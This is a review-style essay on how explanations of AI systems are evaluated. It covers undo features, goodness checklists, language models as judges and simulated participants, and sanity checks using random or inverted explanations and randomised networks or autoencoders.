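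Language models may offer another way to keep corrections separate. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses letting users explain corrections in ordinary sentences, and identifies the main challenge as getting these into the system's memory and learning process. A developer can delete a correction stored only as a note that the system reads before answering, but a correction used in training is as hard to remove as other training data.

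### Does either principle help anyone?

Kulesza and colleagues justified incrementalism and reversibility by their effects on users. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues argue that users and interactive learning systems influence each other so closely that nobody can study the system in isolation. That seems too strong for reversibility, since a program can check whether an undo button restores the old predictions. But they are right about whether either principle benefits people, which a program can't show.

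The best direct evidence on undo comes from CueFlik, a program that learns from examples what kind of picture a user is searching for, such as quiet scenery. In an early study, people's models often got worse towards the end of training, and there was no easy way to go back. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010) then tested a version that let people undo and redo actions, remove examples or return to an earlier model, and found that revision improved models of difficult concepts. People used these options in 68 per cent of the tasks that offered them, and trained better final models in the same amount of time, according to *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011). One participant compared working without them to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".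 The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from undo itself, and models still got somewhat worse towards the end even when people could revise them.

The evidence for showing changes is weaker. CueFlik also had a history display that plotted each model's estimated reliability after every action. People who had it spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better overall. Some seemed to treat the estimate as a score to maximise, and one said, "I wanted the graph to go up". This is evidence against one kind of display, which summarised the whole model without showing how a correction had changed its reasoning.

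Teso and Kersting came closer to testing the effect of watching a system's reasoning change. They showed 17 students a classifier learning over five rounds and asked whether it had learned the correct rule. Without explanations, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 65 per cent when the explanations gradually converged on the rule and 12 per cent when they didn't. The students could evidently follow how the explanations developed, but they made no corrections themselves, and no condition showed them only the final explanation.

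## Can expert judges or language models take the place of participants?

A program can check whether an undo button works, but not whether an explanation is clear or detailed enough for its purpose. An expert can judge those things without being a study participant. Researchers have also begun to use language models to make these judgments and to stand in for users.

### What the Goodness Checklist covers

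Hoffman and colleagues drew up a checklist of seven statements, which a judge marks yes or no for a given explanation:

- it helps me understand how the system works
- it is satisfying
- it is sufficiently detailed
- it is sufficiently complete
- it helps me know how to use the system
- it lets me know how accurate or reliable the system is
- it lets me know how trustworthy the system is

No item on the checklist covers whether the explanation is true. The accuracy item is about the system, so "this model is right 94 per cent of the time" could get a yes even if the figure were invented. This omission is odd because XAITK introduces the checklist by listing accuracy about the thing explained among the marks of a good explanation. The checklist also omits incrementalism and reversibility.

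Judges who did not build the system have no stake in the result and are less likely to fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. But being independent does not give them knowledge of the model. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, used a set of good and deliberately bad explanations to test a different questionnaire. The bad explanation of cruise control mentions a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor" and claims that the device keeps the engine turning at a constant rate, when in fact it keeps the car at a constant speed. A judge who knows cars will reject this, but one who doesn't might well mark every item yes. With a neural network, nearly every judge lacks the knowledge to catch such an error unless someone supplies evidence of what the network did.

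A yes on every item therefore shows that an informed outsider found the explanation clear and sufficient. It may not show that a second outsider would agree, since data on the checklist's reliability are still needed, according to XAITK. The answers also depend a lot on the judge's background, because what helps one expert understand a system may be obvious or baffling to another. In *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, Johs (2024) had biomedical researchers think aloud as they applied the checklist to four explanatory statements. Johs also asked them about relevance, which has no item of its own. The paper notes that the field has no consensus on what a good explanation entails.

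### Judges who could look up the answers

In *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, Mamun (2021) gave judges the evidence that the checklist leaves out. A conference version of this work, *Assessing Collaborative Explanations of AI using Explanation Goodness Criteria*, states that nobody had yet investigated such criteria systematically.

People wrote the explanations, rather than an algorithm. Mamun's website showed pictures of tools in ten versions, for example as a sketch or inside a leafy frame. It also showed the labels an image classifier had given each picture and whether they were right. A group of users browsed the pictures and posted what they noticed on a question-and-answer site. One wrote that the classifier tended to mistake tools for plants when a frame came very close to the tool.

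The researchers split the posts into 95 statements, and two raters judged each one independently. To assess correctness, the raters compared the statements with the classifier's results. They excluded those they could not check, such as opinions, leaving 79. The researchers mixed these with 18 foils, statements that were true of a different image classifier.

| | Both raters: correct | At least one rater: partly correct | Both raters: incorrect |
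|---|---|---|---|
| 79 statements about this classifier | 66 | 12 | 1 |
| 18 foils | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The foils are the best part of the design. Without them, 66 correct statements out of 79 could mean that the explanations were true, or that the raters approved of anything plausible. Since the raters accepted only one foil outright, they were evidently checking. (Some of the six partly correct foils may really have been partly true of both classifiers.)

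Mamun measured the raters' agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. When they sorted 77 statements into fact and opinion, they agreed on 70, or 91 per cent. But both called most statements factual, so they would have agreed on roughly 73 per cent by chance, and kappa was only 0.67. Kappa was 0.76 for correctness and 0.57 for scope, meaning how many pictures a statement covered. Even with the same records, the raters disagreed fairly often about how general a statement was. Readability was measured by a standard formula instead of raters, and the posts scored at about a sixth-grade reading level.

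The raters scored only correctness, one of the four criteria that Mueller and colleagues named. The closest thing to a completeness test was a comparison with a second group, who studied the same pictures and kept their own list of findings. That list matched the posts on all but one or two occasions.

The method also worked because few of the statements were about why the classifier behaves as it does. Both raters classed 69 of the 95 as answering a "what" question and only 9 as answering "why". A judge can use the records to confirm that the classifier mistakes framed tools for plants, but would need experiments on the classifier, such as hiding or altering parts of the picture, to find out why.

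Mamun then tested the explanations on users. Students who had the posts answered 65 per cent of questions about the classifier's behaviour correctly, against 54 per cent for students who had only the pictures and results. In a second experiment, students rated the posts as more satisfying, complete and trustworthy than example pictures. The explanations that the judges had approved therefore helped people, but neither experiment included a worse set of posts, so they don't show whether posts that the judges scored lower would have helped less.

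### Language models as judges

To use a language model as a judge, a researcher gives it an explanation, some context, a list of criteria and a rating scale. The model returns a score for each criterion, usually with a short justification. This costs little enough to repeat thousands of times. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) collected over 17,000 such evaluations, mostly of explanations for models trained on artificial data. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (whether the explanation helps someone take the right next step). It did so in one of four roles, such as a manager or an end user with no technical background.

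Forty-eight people also rated explanations of two models that predict whether customers will leave a telephone company. Four text explanations, each rated on eight criteria, gave 32 average ratings to compare. GPT-5.4's averages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the people's, where 1 would mean the same order, and differed from them by 0.87 points on average.

This agreement is of limited use because the 32 ratings mix different criteria. People and GPT-5.4 could agree that all the explanations were clearer than they were actionable, yet disagree about which was the most actionable. To choose between explanations, a judge needs to agree with people within a criterion, and there is very little evidence of that here. Within single criteria, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed people's order. Each correlation is based on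 only four explanations and could easily be due to chance, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the patterns exploratory.

The faithfulness ratings are even more doubtful. For two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP (which uses Shapley values), Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these ratings with a removal test much like the deletion measure. The correlation was −0.13, so the two were almost unrelated. Removal tests have faults too, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove the judge wrong. However, the judge couldn't run the model being explained. It received the explanation, the prediction, some of the input, and the names of the model type and explanation method. The choice of method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. A judge that favoured SHAP because of its reputation could produce that pattern. Researchers could test this by removing the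 method's name, or by labelling LIME's scores as SHAP's and seeing whether the rating rises.

A judge might also reward fluent writing. This would matter most for explanations written by language models, which usually read well whether or not they are true. To check for this, a researcher can write a false explanation (a foil) of the same length and style as each true one, and count how often the judge prefers the true one. If the judge can't tell them apart, its ratings might still be usable for clarity but not for correctness. In that case, giving the judge the system's outputs on altered inputs to compare with the explanation would probably help more than rewording the instructions.

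The choice of judge matters too, since Young's two automatic judges disagreed. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues tried two other language models and found broadly similar patterns, but this doesn't establish that language models agree with people.

### Language models as participants

A researcher can run an entire user study on a language model instead of asking for an expert verdict. The model gets the participants' instructions, cases and questions, and each run counts as one participant.

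Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a published study with seven language models in place of the human participants. The original participants had seen an app's verdicts on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some got causal explanations and others got counterfactual ones. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's verdicts on new cases shown without explanations, and said how confident they felt.

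The two models that came closest, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. They did best on the predictions and worst on confidence. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 matched people better than the 70-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not always better. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on the original study, in which case some of the agreement would come from memorization. Running the simulation before the human study, or at least before its publication, would rule this out.

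Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The people and models used four measurements to distinguish two species of iris, sometimes with an explanation from LIME, sometimes with one that pointed to similar flowers, and sometimes with none. The people and both models gave different ratings when they had an explanation than when they had none.

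The accuracy of people's predictions depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The likely reason is that every participant also saw a table of average measurements for both species. One sample flower had petals 5.6 centimetres long, exactly the average for one of the species, and GPT-4o could probably classify it from that alone. A study with only GPT-4o as its participant would have found that explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Any simulated study needs a condition without explanations to show whether the model can make accurate predictions without them.

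GPT-4o's ratings also varied far less from run to run than people's ratings varied from person to person. For understandability, the statistic that compares differences between explanations with variation among participants was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. Thirty-eight runs of one model are more like one participant answering 38 times, so a significance test that counts them as 38 people will make almost any difference look certain. Replacing people with GPT-4o also loses the variation that shows how many readers an explanation doesn't work for.

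More recent evidence comes from outside explainable AI. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that prevented it from simulating them accurately. Newer models may imitate people better, but greater ability can also make a model a worse stand-in. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced classic experiments but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", a tendency to be more accurate than real people.

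A language model could give high marks to an explanation that no person could use. For example, a capable model might work out a small network's output from a printout of its weights, which almost no human reader could do. Instructing the model to act as a layperson may not solve this. GPT-5.4 did give lower ratings for clarity and simplicity in the end-user role, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged over all four roles when they compared it with people, so we don't know whether real end users would have agreed. It would be better to include some explanations that people are known to find too hard and check whether the simulated participants also fail on them. A small group of real people also has to work through some of the same cases, so that researchers can calibrate the simulated results against theirs.

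Simulated participants have a more modest use in preparing a study. *UnexpectedParrots* describes reading their reasoning to check whether a question comes across as the researcher intended before any person answers it. Finding misread questions early is useful even if the simulated answers are worthless.

### Language models as readers who predict

A language model can also take the reader's place in forward simulation, as in the test by Mayne and colleagues. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simpler score than theirs, prediction accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. This score depends on the reader as well as the explanation, although it looks more objective than a rating because each prediction is checked against the system's real output. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*,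 asked people and language models to predict how a model would answer a changed version of a yes-or-no question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". The model's own explanations helped both people and language models predict its answers, but they raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them.

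Mayne and colleagues remove some of this effect by dividing each gain by the room for improvement. If one reader goes from 50 to 75 per cent and another from 80 to 90, the raw gains are 25 and 10 points, but both have halved their errors. A researcher still can't tell from this which reader is more like the intended users.

A reader may be able to predict a system's output without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers that, for example, guess a person's occupation from a short biography. The test cases were chosen so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a reader that always gave the true occupation would score 50 per cent. Yet language models given only the task and the class names scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. They must therefore have reproduced at least 40 per cent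 of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

Explanations added little to what readers already knew. In one comparison, a method described the classifier's "dentist" class with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against that class. Another method used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in its favour. Readers did equally well with both, averaging 71 per cent. Explanations helped most clearly on a harder task, sorting texts by easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, where readers' own knowledge was less help.

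One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the reader has to choose between Class 0 and Class 1, but Poché and colleagues found that this rewards any explanation that reveals the names. The method came from *ConSim* (2025), an earlier framework by some of the same researchers. To test it, they made up an explanation that gave only the hidden names, in effect that Class 0 means "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Explanations in ordinary sentences can also give away the output if they are about the case the reader has to predict, as "the missed payments justify refusal" does. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses only explanations that point to parts of the input.

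Poché and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- use more cases in which the classifier is wrong, so that knowing the true answer is less help
- choose new or difficult tasks that the reader can't solve from prior knowledge
- include an explanation that only leaks the answer, and distrust any ranking in which it wins
- report results for several readers, with the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance

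The advice about several readers may not provide independent checks, because three of the four language models tested agreed with one another on about 85 per cent of predictions and so probably shared the same shortcuts. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such gain from explanations. All four were small models working without written reasoning, and larger ones might make better use of explanations, or need them even less.

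None of these precautions shows that a language model learns from an explanation what a person would. *ConSim* cites Bombassei De Bona and colleagues for the claim that conclusions from simulated users tend to match those from real ones, but their evidence is a single study in which the best models matched six of nine outcomes. *ConSim* presents simulated users as an approximation that can show where human studies would be worth the money.

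## How are automatic measures tested with deliberately bad explanations?

Mamun mixed statements about a different classifier in with the real ones to see whether the raters would reject them. Researchers can test an automatic measure the same way, by giving it an explanation they know is bad. If the bad explanation scores about as well as a real one, a good score on that measure is not evidence of a good explanation.

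The loan model refuses anyone with missed payments or high debts. For an applicant who has both, an explanation that names only income is bad, because income has no effect. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the output when the named feature is removed, is 0.00 for both income and missed payments, so it doesn't distinguish the bad explanation from a true one. Sufficiency, where lower is better, distinguishes them because it is 0.60 for income and 0.00 for missed payments.

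It is harder to know that an explanation of a neural network is bad, because nobody knows the true explanation. The simplest solution is to produce the explanation without using the model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) used one program that always highlighted the first word of a text and another that highlighted every word. Both scored below Anchors, an established method designed to be faithful.

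*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) created bad explanations by withholding information from the explanation generator. The generator normally receives two sentences and a label indicating whether one follows from the other, but for the bad explanations it received only one of these three inputs. The paper concedes that explanations written from all three aren't guaranteed to be faithful, only less defective. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the model itself to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful.

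### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) damaged a model to see whether its saliency maps would change. A saliency map is a feature attribution for a picture, which shades each pixel by its importance. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. At each stage they drew the map again and compared it with the original. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as more of the weights become random.

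Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's later layers. Guided BackProp, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because it produced much the same map even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails in this way can't help anyone debug a model.

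"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a second test, in which a network was trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. The network did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided BackProp, one of the explanation methods tested, still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had affected the network's answer.

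Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the baseline is a black picture, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a white digit survives randomisation, though the signs of the scores do not. The maps from before and after randomisation still resembled each other if the signs were ignored, but with the signs included, their correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An analyst looking at the picture could easily have missed this change. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

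Later papers disputed the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both outline it because there is nothing else to outline. In the paper's version of the test, each picture contained a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

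Failing the test is still informative if the pictures allow the maps to differ, but passing is much less so. A program that ignored the network and returned new random static each time would pass, because its output after randomisation would look nothing like its output before.

### Random and inverted explanations

Suppose an explanation scores 0.70 on a measure where higher is better. Whether that is good depends on what other explanations of the same output would score. Researchers have often subtracted the score of a random explanation. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the score of the inverse, which ranks the features backwards:

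$$\text{QGE} = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

QGE stands for Quality Gap Estimate, $q$ is any measure of quality and $e$ is the explanation. If the original explanation gives missed payments 0.40, debts 0.15 and income 0.05, the inverse gives missed payments 0.05, debts 0.15 and income 0.40.

The choice of control can change the conclusion completely, as these invented numbers show:

| Explanation | Score | Real explanation's lead |
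|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.70 | |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Inverted | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The real explanation looks hardly better than chance when compared with the random control, but excellent when compared with the inverted one. Eiras-Franco and colleagues argue that a large gap between the real and inverted explanations suggests many random explanations would score somewhere in between, but here the only random one scored almost as well as the real one. Drawing more random explanations would settle the question. If 98 out of 100 score below 0.70, the first draw was lucky and the real explanation is good by this measure. If only 60 do, the real explanation is not terrible, but the same is true of most explanations.

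The second case can arise when several features would each have been enough. For the earlier model that refuses for missed payments or high debts, insertion scores a ranking by restoring hidden features one by one. Any ranking that starts with missed payments or debts scores 0.75, and any ranking that starts with income scores 0.60. The ranking "missed payments, debts, income" therefore scores 0.15 higher than its inverse, but three of the other five possible rankings also score 0.75.

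Comparing an explanation with its inverse is still useful here, because it reveals a mistake that the raw score does not. "Missed payments, income, debts" also scores 0.75, although it wrongly ranks income above debts. Its inverse starts with debts and scores 0.75 as well, so the gap between the two scores is zero.

A single random explanation is also a noisy control. Suppose two explanations of the same output score 0.70 and 0.60, and each gets its own random control. If the controls happen to score 0.65 and 0.40, the differences are 0.05 and 0.20, so the worse explanation appears better. Eiras-Franco and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They used data with ten features and scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings for each of five inputs. Subtracting the score of the inverse ranking kept 85 per cent of pairs in their original order. Matching that took more than six random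 controls per explanation, whereas the inverse needs only one extra calculation.

This tests efficiency, since it treats the original measure's ranking as correct. The inverse also gave almost no advantage with Faithfulness Correlation, which often returns different results for the same input.

### One control for each kind of defect

A measure can reject one kind of bad explanation and accept another. The table below gives four attributions for the earlier loan refusal in which missed payments, debts and income act independently. The last two columns show the sum of the scores, which should be 0.60, and the result of a deletion test, where lower is better.

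| Attribution | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Sum | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Inverted | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Doubled | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Flattened | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

As before, the sum check accepts the inverted attribution. Deletion rejects it but accepts the doubled scores, because deletion uses only the order of the features. Both tests accept the flattened attribution, although an applicant reading it would think income mattered nearly as much as missed payments.

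Passing the inverted control proves that a measure can detect a reversed ranking, but not that it can detect exaggerated or flattened scores. Testing for those requires controls that contain them. Even measures that reject every obviously bad explanation may disagree about better ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three definitions of faithfulness and shows that no two always rank explanations the same way.

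### Small noise and severe disruption

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without true explanations nobody can establish whether a measure is valid (measures what it is supposed to), but that its reliability can still be tested. Their software, MetaQuantus, does this by adding two levels of noise to either the picture or the network's weights.

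The first level is too weak to change the network's prediction. The measure's scores should stay about the same, and it should still rank explanation methods in the same order. The second level is strong enough to change the prediction, and the scores should then change clearly and get worse. MetaQuantus turns each of these four expectations into a number between 0 and 1 and averages them:

$$\text{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\text{IAC}_{NR} + \text{IAC}_{AR} + \text{IEC}_{NR} + \text{IEC}_{AR}\big)$$

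These are some of the results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. NR marks weak noise and AR marks strong noise. IAC compares the scores. IEC compares the rankings under weak noise, but under strong noise it is the share of scores that got worse. Each range covers noise in the picture and noise in the weights.

| Measure | Overall result | Scores that got worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|
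| Pixel-Flipping, a relative of deletion | 0.70 | 57–86% |
| Adebayo and colleagues' weight test | 0.70 | 54–72% |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 3–20% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.48 | 47–55% |

In the pointing game, a single pixel that lands in the right place by chance can earn an explanation a full score, even after the network has been badly damaged. None of the ten measures tested with MetaQuantus scored close to the ideal of 1, but part of the shortfall comes from how MetaQuantus calculates the score. It uses an average p-value to judge whether a measure's scores stay the same under weak noise. P-values average about 0.5 when there is no real difference, so even a measure unaffected by the noise would get only about 0.5 on this part. Most measures got roughly that score.

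After adding strong noise, MetaQuantus generates a new explanation of the disrupted network, and that explanation might be accurate. If so, there would be no reason for a measure of correctness alone to give it a lower score.

Pixel-Flipping's result on pictures of clothing rose from 0.58 to 0.80 when Eiras-Franco and colleagues' inverse replaced a random explanation as the control. The results for two measures of whether an attribution highlights the right part of the picture hardly changed.

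### Trained and random language models

Similar controls have cast doubt on automatic descriptions of what happens inside language models. Researchers often produce these descriptions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope that each item, called a feature, stands for one concept. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of it. The description's score depends on how well a language model can use it to tell which words or passages activate the feature.

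*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained models and for copies with random weights. The models were from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A further control replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, so the features had nothing consistent to respond to.

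That control scored close to chance, so the measure could detect a complete absence of structure. But in the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores were further apart in smaller models, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

Many features of the random models responded to one particular word, such as "papers" or "trainers". Random weights still turn the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find it, and a feature like that is easy to describe. To detect the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words:

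$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $t$. (The program counts tokens, which can also be parts of words.) A feature that responds only to "papers" has a spread of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features combined a wide spread with a good description. In random models it generally stayed low.

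Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of features in random models may well be correct. If a feature responds to "papers" and its description mentions that word, the description deserves its high score. But they argue that a high average score can't show that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned in training. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find such concepts.

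Research in 2026 supports this narrower conclusion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the features changed each time the autoencoder was retrained from a new random start. It suggests stability as an additional check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in models' raw internal dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its scores were 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral. The problem therefore lies with particular measures and methods, and a random model can be a useful control.

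Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. In their mildest version, each feature started in a random direction and was kept close to it during training. Descriptions of these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and the features worked about as well for editing facts in the model's output.

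However, "close" is a loose description, because each direction could move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the result for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, so that measure does detect the more severe defect. A test that looked for concepts such as sentiment or profession in single features did not detect it, because the autoencoder with fixed random directions and the trained one both scored 0.70.

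Autoencoders were also tested on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

The most extreme control is to give no explanation at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test in which a language model reads a description of a feature and some passages with marked words, then says whether the marked words fit the description. The program that prepared the passages had marked an average of 3.6 words where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. Chen had set the rule to expect a certain number of marks in inactive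 passages, but a version without this information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features, at 0.902 to 0.844.

The language models don't seem to have used the count themselves, and a fairer test gave a better result. Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points and had a model predict how active each feature would be. Its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the explanation, and no longer does when the explanations are shuffled.

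Researchers mostly use these scores to compare autoencoders, and Chen did not show that any published ranking was wrong. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the type of autoencoder affected the scores less than the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions did.

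## Why did so few studies vary the quality of explanations?

Researchers have tested automatic measures by giving them explanations known to be bad, but they had hardly ever tried this on people when Mueller and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2019. Mueller and colleagues found that most studies had neither judged the goodness of their explanations in advance nor varied it, and that none had a control in which explanations were "manifestly deficient". Without such a control, an experiment may show that people do better with explanations than without them, but not that the explanations have to be true to help.

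### What the studies compared

Mueller and colleagues included a study if a real or simulated AI system had some feature that counted as an explanation and people evaluated that explanation in some way. Their appendix summarises more than thirty studies, published between 1981 and 2018, on systems that recommended films, advised auditors or planned how a robot should stack blocks. It also includes a questionnaire about what 146 doctors wanted from advice systems, and that questionnaire had no explanations to vary.

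Most studies had fewer than 100 participants, and those that relied on college students typically had about 20. The largest recruited 1,250 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Many experiments compared an explanation with no explanation. Mueller and colleagues single out a 2012 study by Kulesza and colleagues as one of the cleanest. Sixty-two students used a music recommender, and one group first received a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked. That group understood the recommender better, both at the start and five days later. Nobody received a tutorial with mistakes, so the study can't show how much of the benefit depended on the tutorial being right.

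Other experiments compared several kinds of explanation. In a study from 2000, Herlocker and colleagues showed 78 users of a film website 21 different explanations for the same recommendation, and looked at which made them most likely to see the film. Because this measures persuasiveness, a false explanation could have scored highest.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) varied the complexity of explanations. Across six experiments, a total of 600 people used sets of rules to answer questions such as whether an imaginary alien would like a meal. Longer rule sets made people slower, less accurate and less satisfied. But an answer counted as accurate if it followed from the case and the rules, so the explanation was true by definition.

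The most telling example is a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of a simulated detector. The researchers set the detector to make half as many mistakes as earlier participants for some students, and twice as many for others. Telling students why the detector might go wrong increased their reliance on it, even when it didn't deserve their trust. The researchers had therefore varied the detector's quality and found that an explanation could raise trust too far, but they did not vary the quality of the explanation.

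### Is the claim accurate?

Mueller and colleagues treat the claim that nobody varied the goodness of explanations as the same as the claim that nobody used a plainly deficient control. But a researcher could vary goodness without such a control, by comparing a good explanation with a slightly better one.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied both soundness and completeness in their 2013 music study. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that one group, for example, received explanations with low soundness and high completeness, while another received explanations with medium levels of both. Mueller and colleagues must have known about this experiment, because they cite it in the same section of their review.

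Whether it contradicts them depends on what "manifestly" means. The researchers knew that the least sound explanations, which replaced the recommender's decision trees with a simple rule, were false, but the participants' ratings suggest that the fault was much less obvious to them. A simplified rule may also be a rough guide to what the system will do. An explanation that named a feature the recommender never used would have been much more obviously deficient.

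Two other studies in the appendix come close to having a deficient control, though neither was about explaining an AI system. Williams and colleagues (2016) built a program that collected learners' explanations of maths problems and used ratings from other learners to choose the most helpful. They then ran a test with 524 people. One group saw explanations the program had rejected, while others saw accepted explanations, explanations by instructors, or none. The rejected explanations were presumably worse, but nobody had established what was wrong with them.

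Shafto and colleagues (2014) came closer to varying the quality of explanations. Learners had to work out a pattern in a set of 27 cards after seeing only three. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen to reveal the pattern, and others saw cards drawn at random, a deliberate defect. The researchers also told some learners that a teacher had chosen the random cards, and others that the teacher's cards were drawn at random. This separated the quality of the examples from learners' beliefs about it.

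"No study" is therefore a little too strong for the appendix as a whole, but roughly right for explanations of AI systems, provided that "deficient" means outright wrong and not merely oversimplified.

### Why researchers left quality alone

Mueller and colleagues come closest to giving a reason when they say researchers assumed that good explanations had to have qualities such as correctness or completeness. Researchers often seem to have also assumed that their own explanations were correct. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that researchers too often assume their explanations are faithful. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found papers that claimed to need no human experiments because their systems were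 explainable by design. Other papers treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language.

The assumption was more reasonable for the older systems in the review. An expert system that prints the rules it has just applied is unlikely to misreport them. In Ye and Johnson's 1995 study of auditors, the experimenters wrote both the simulated system's conclusions and its explanations, so they had no reason to wonder whether the two matched.

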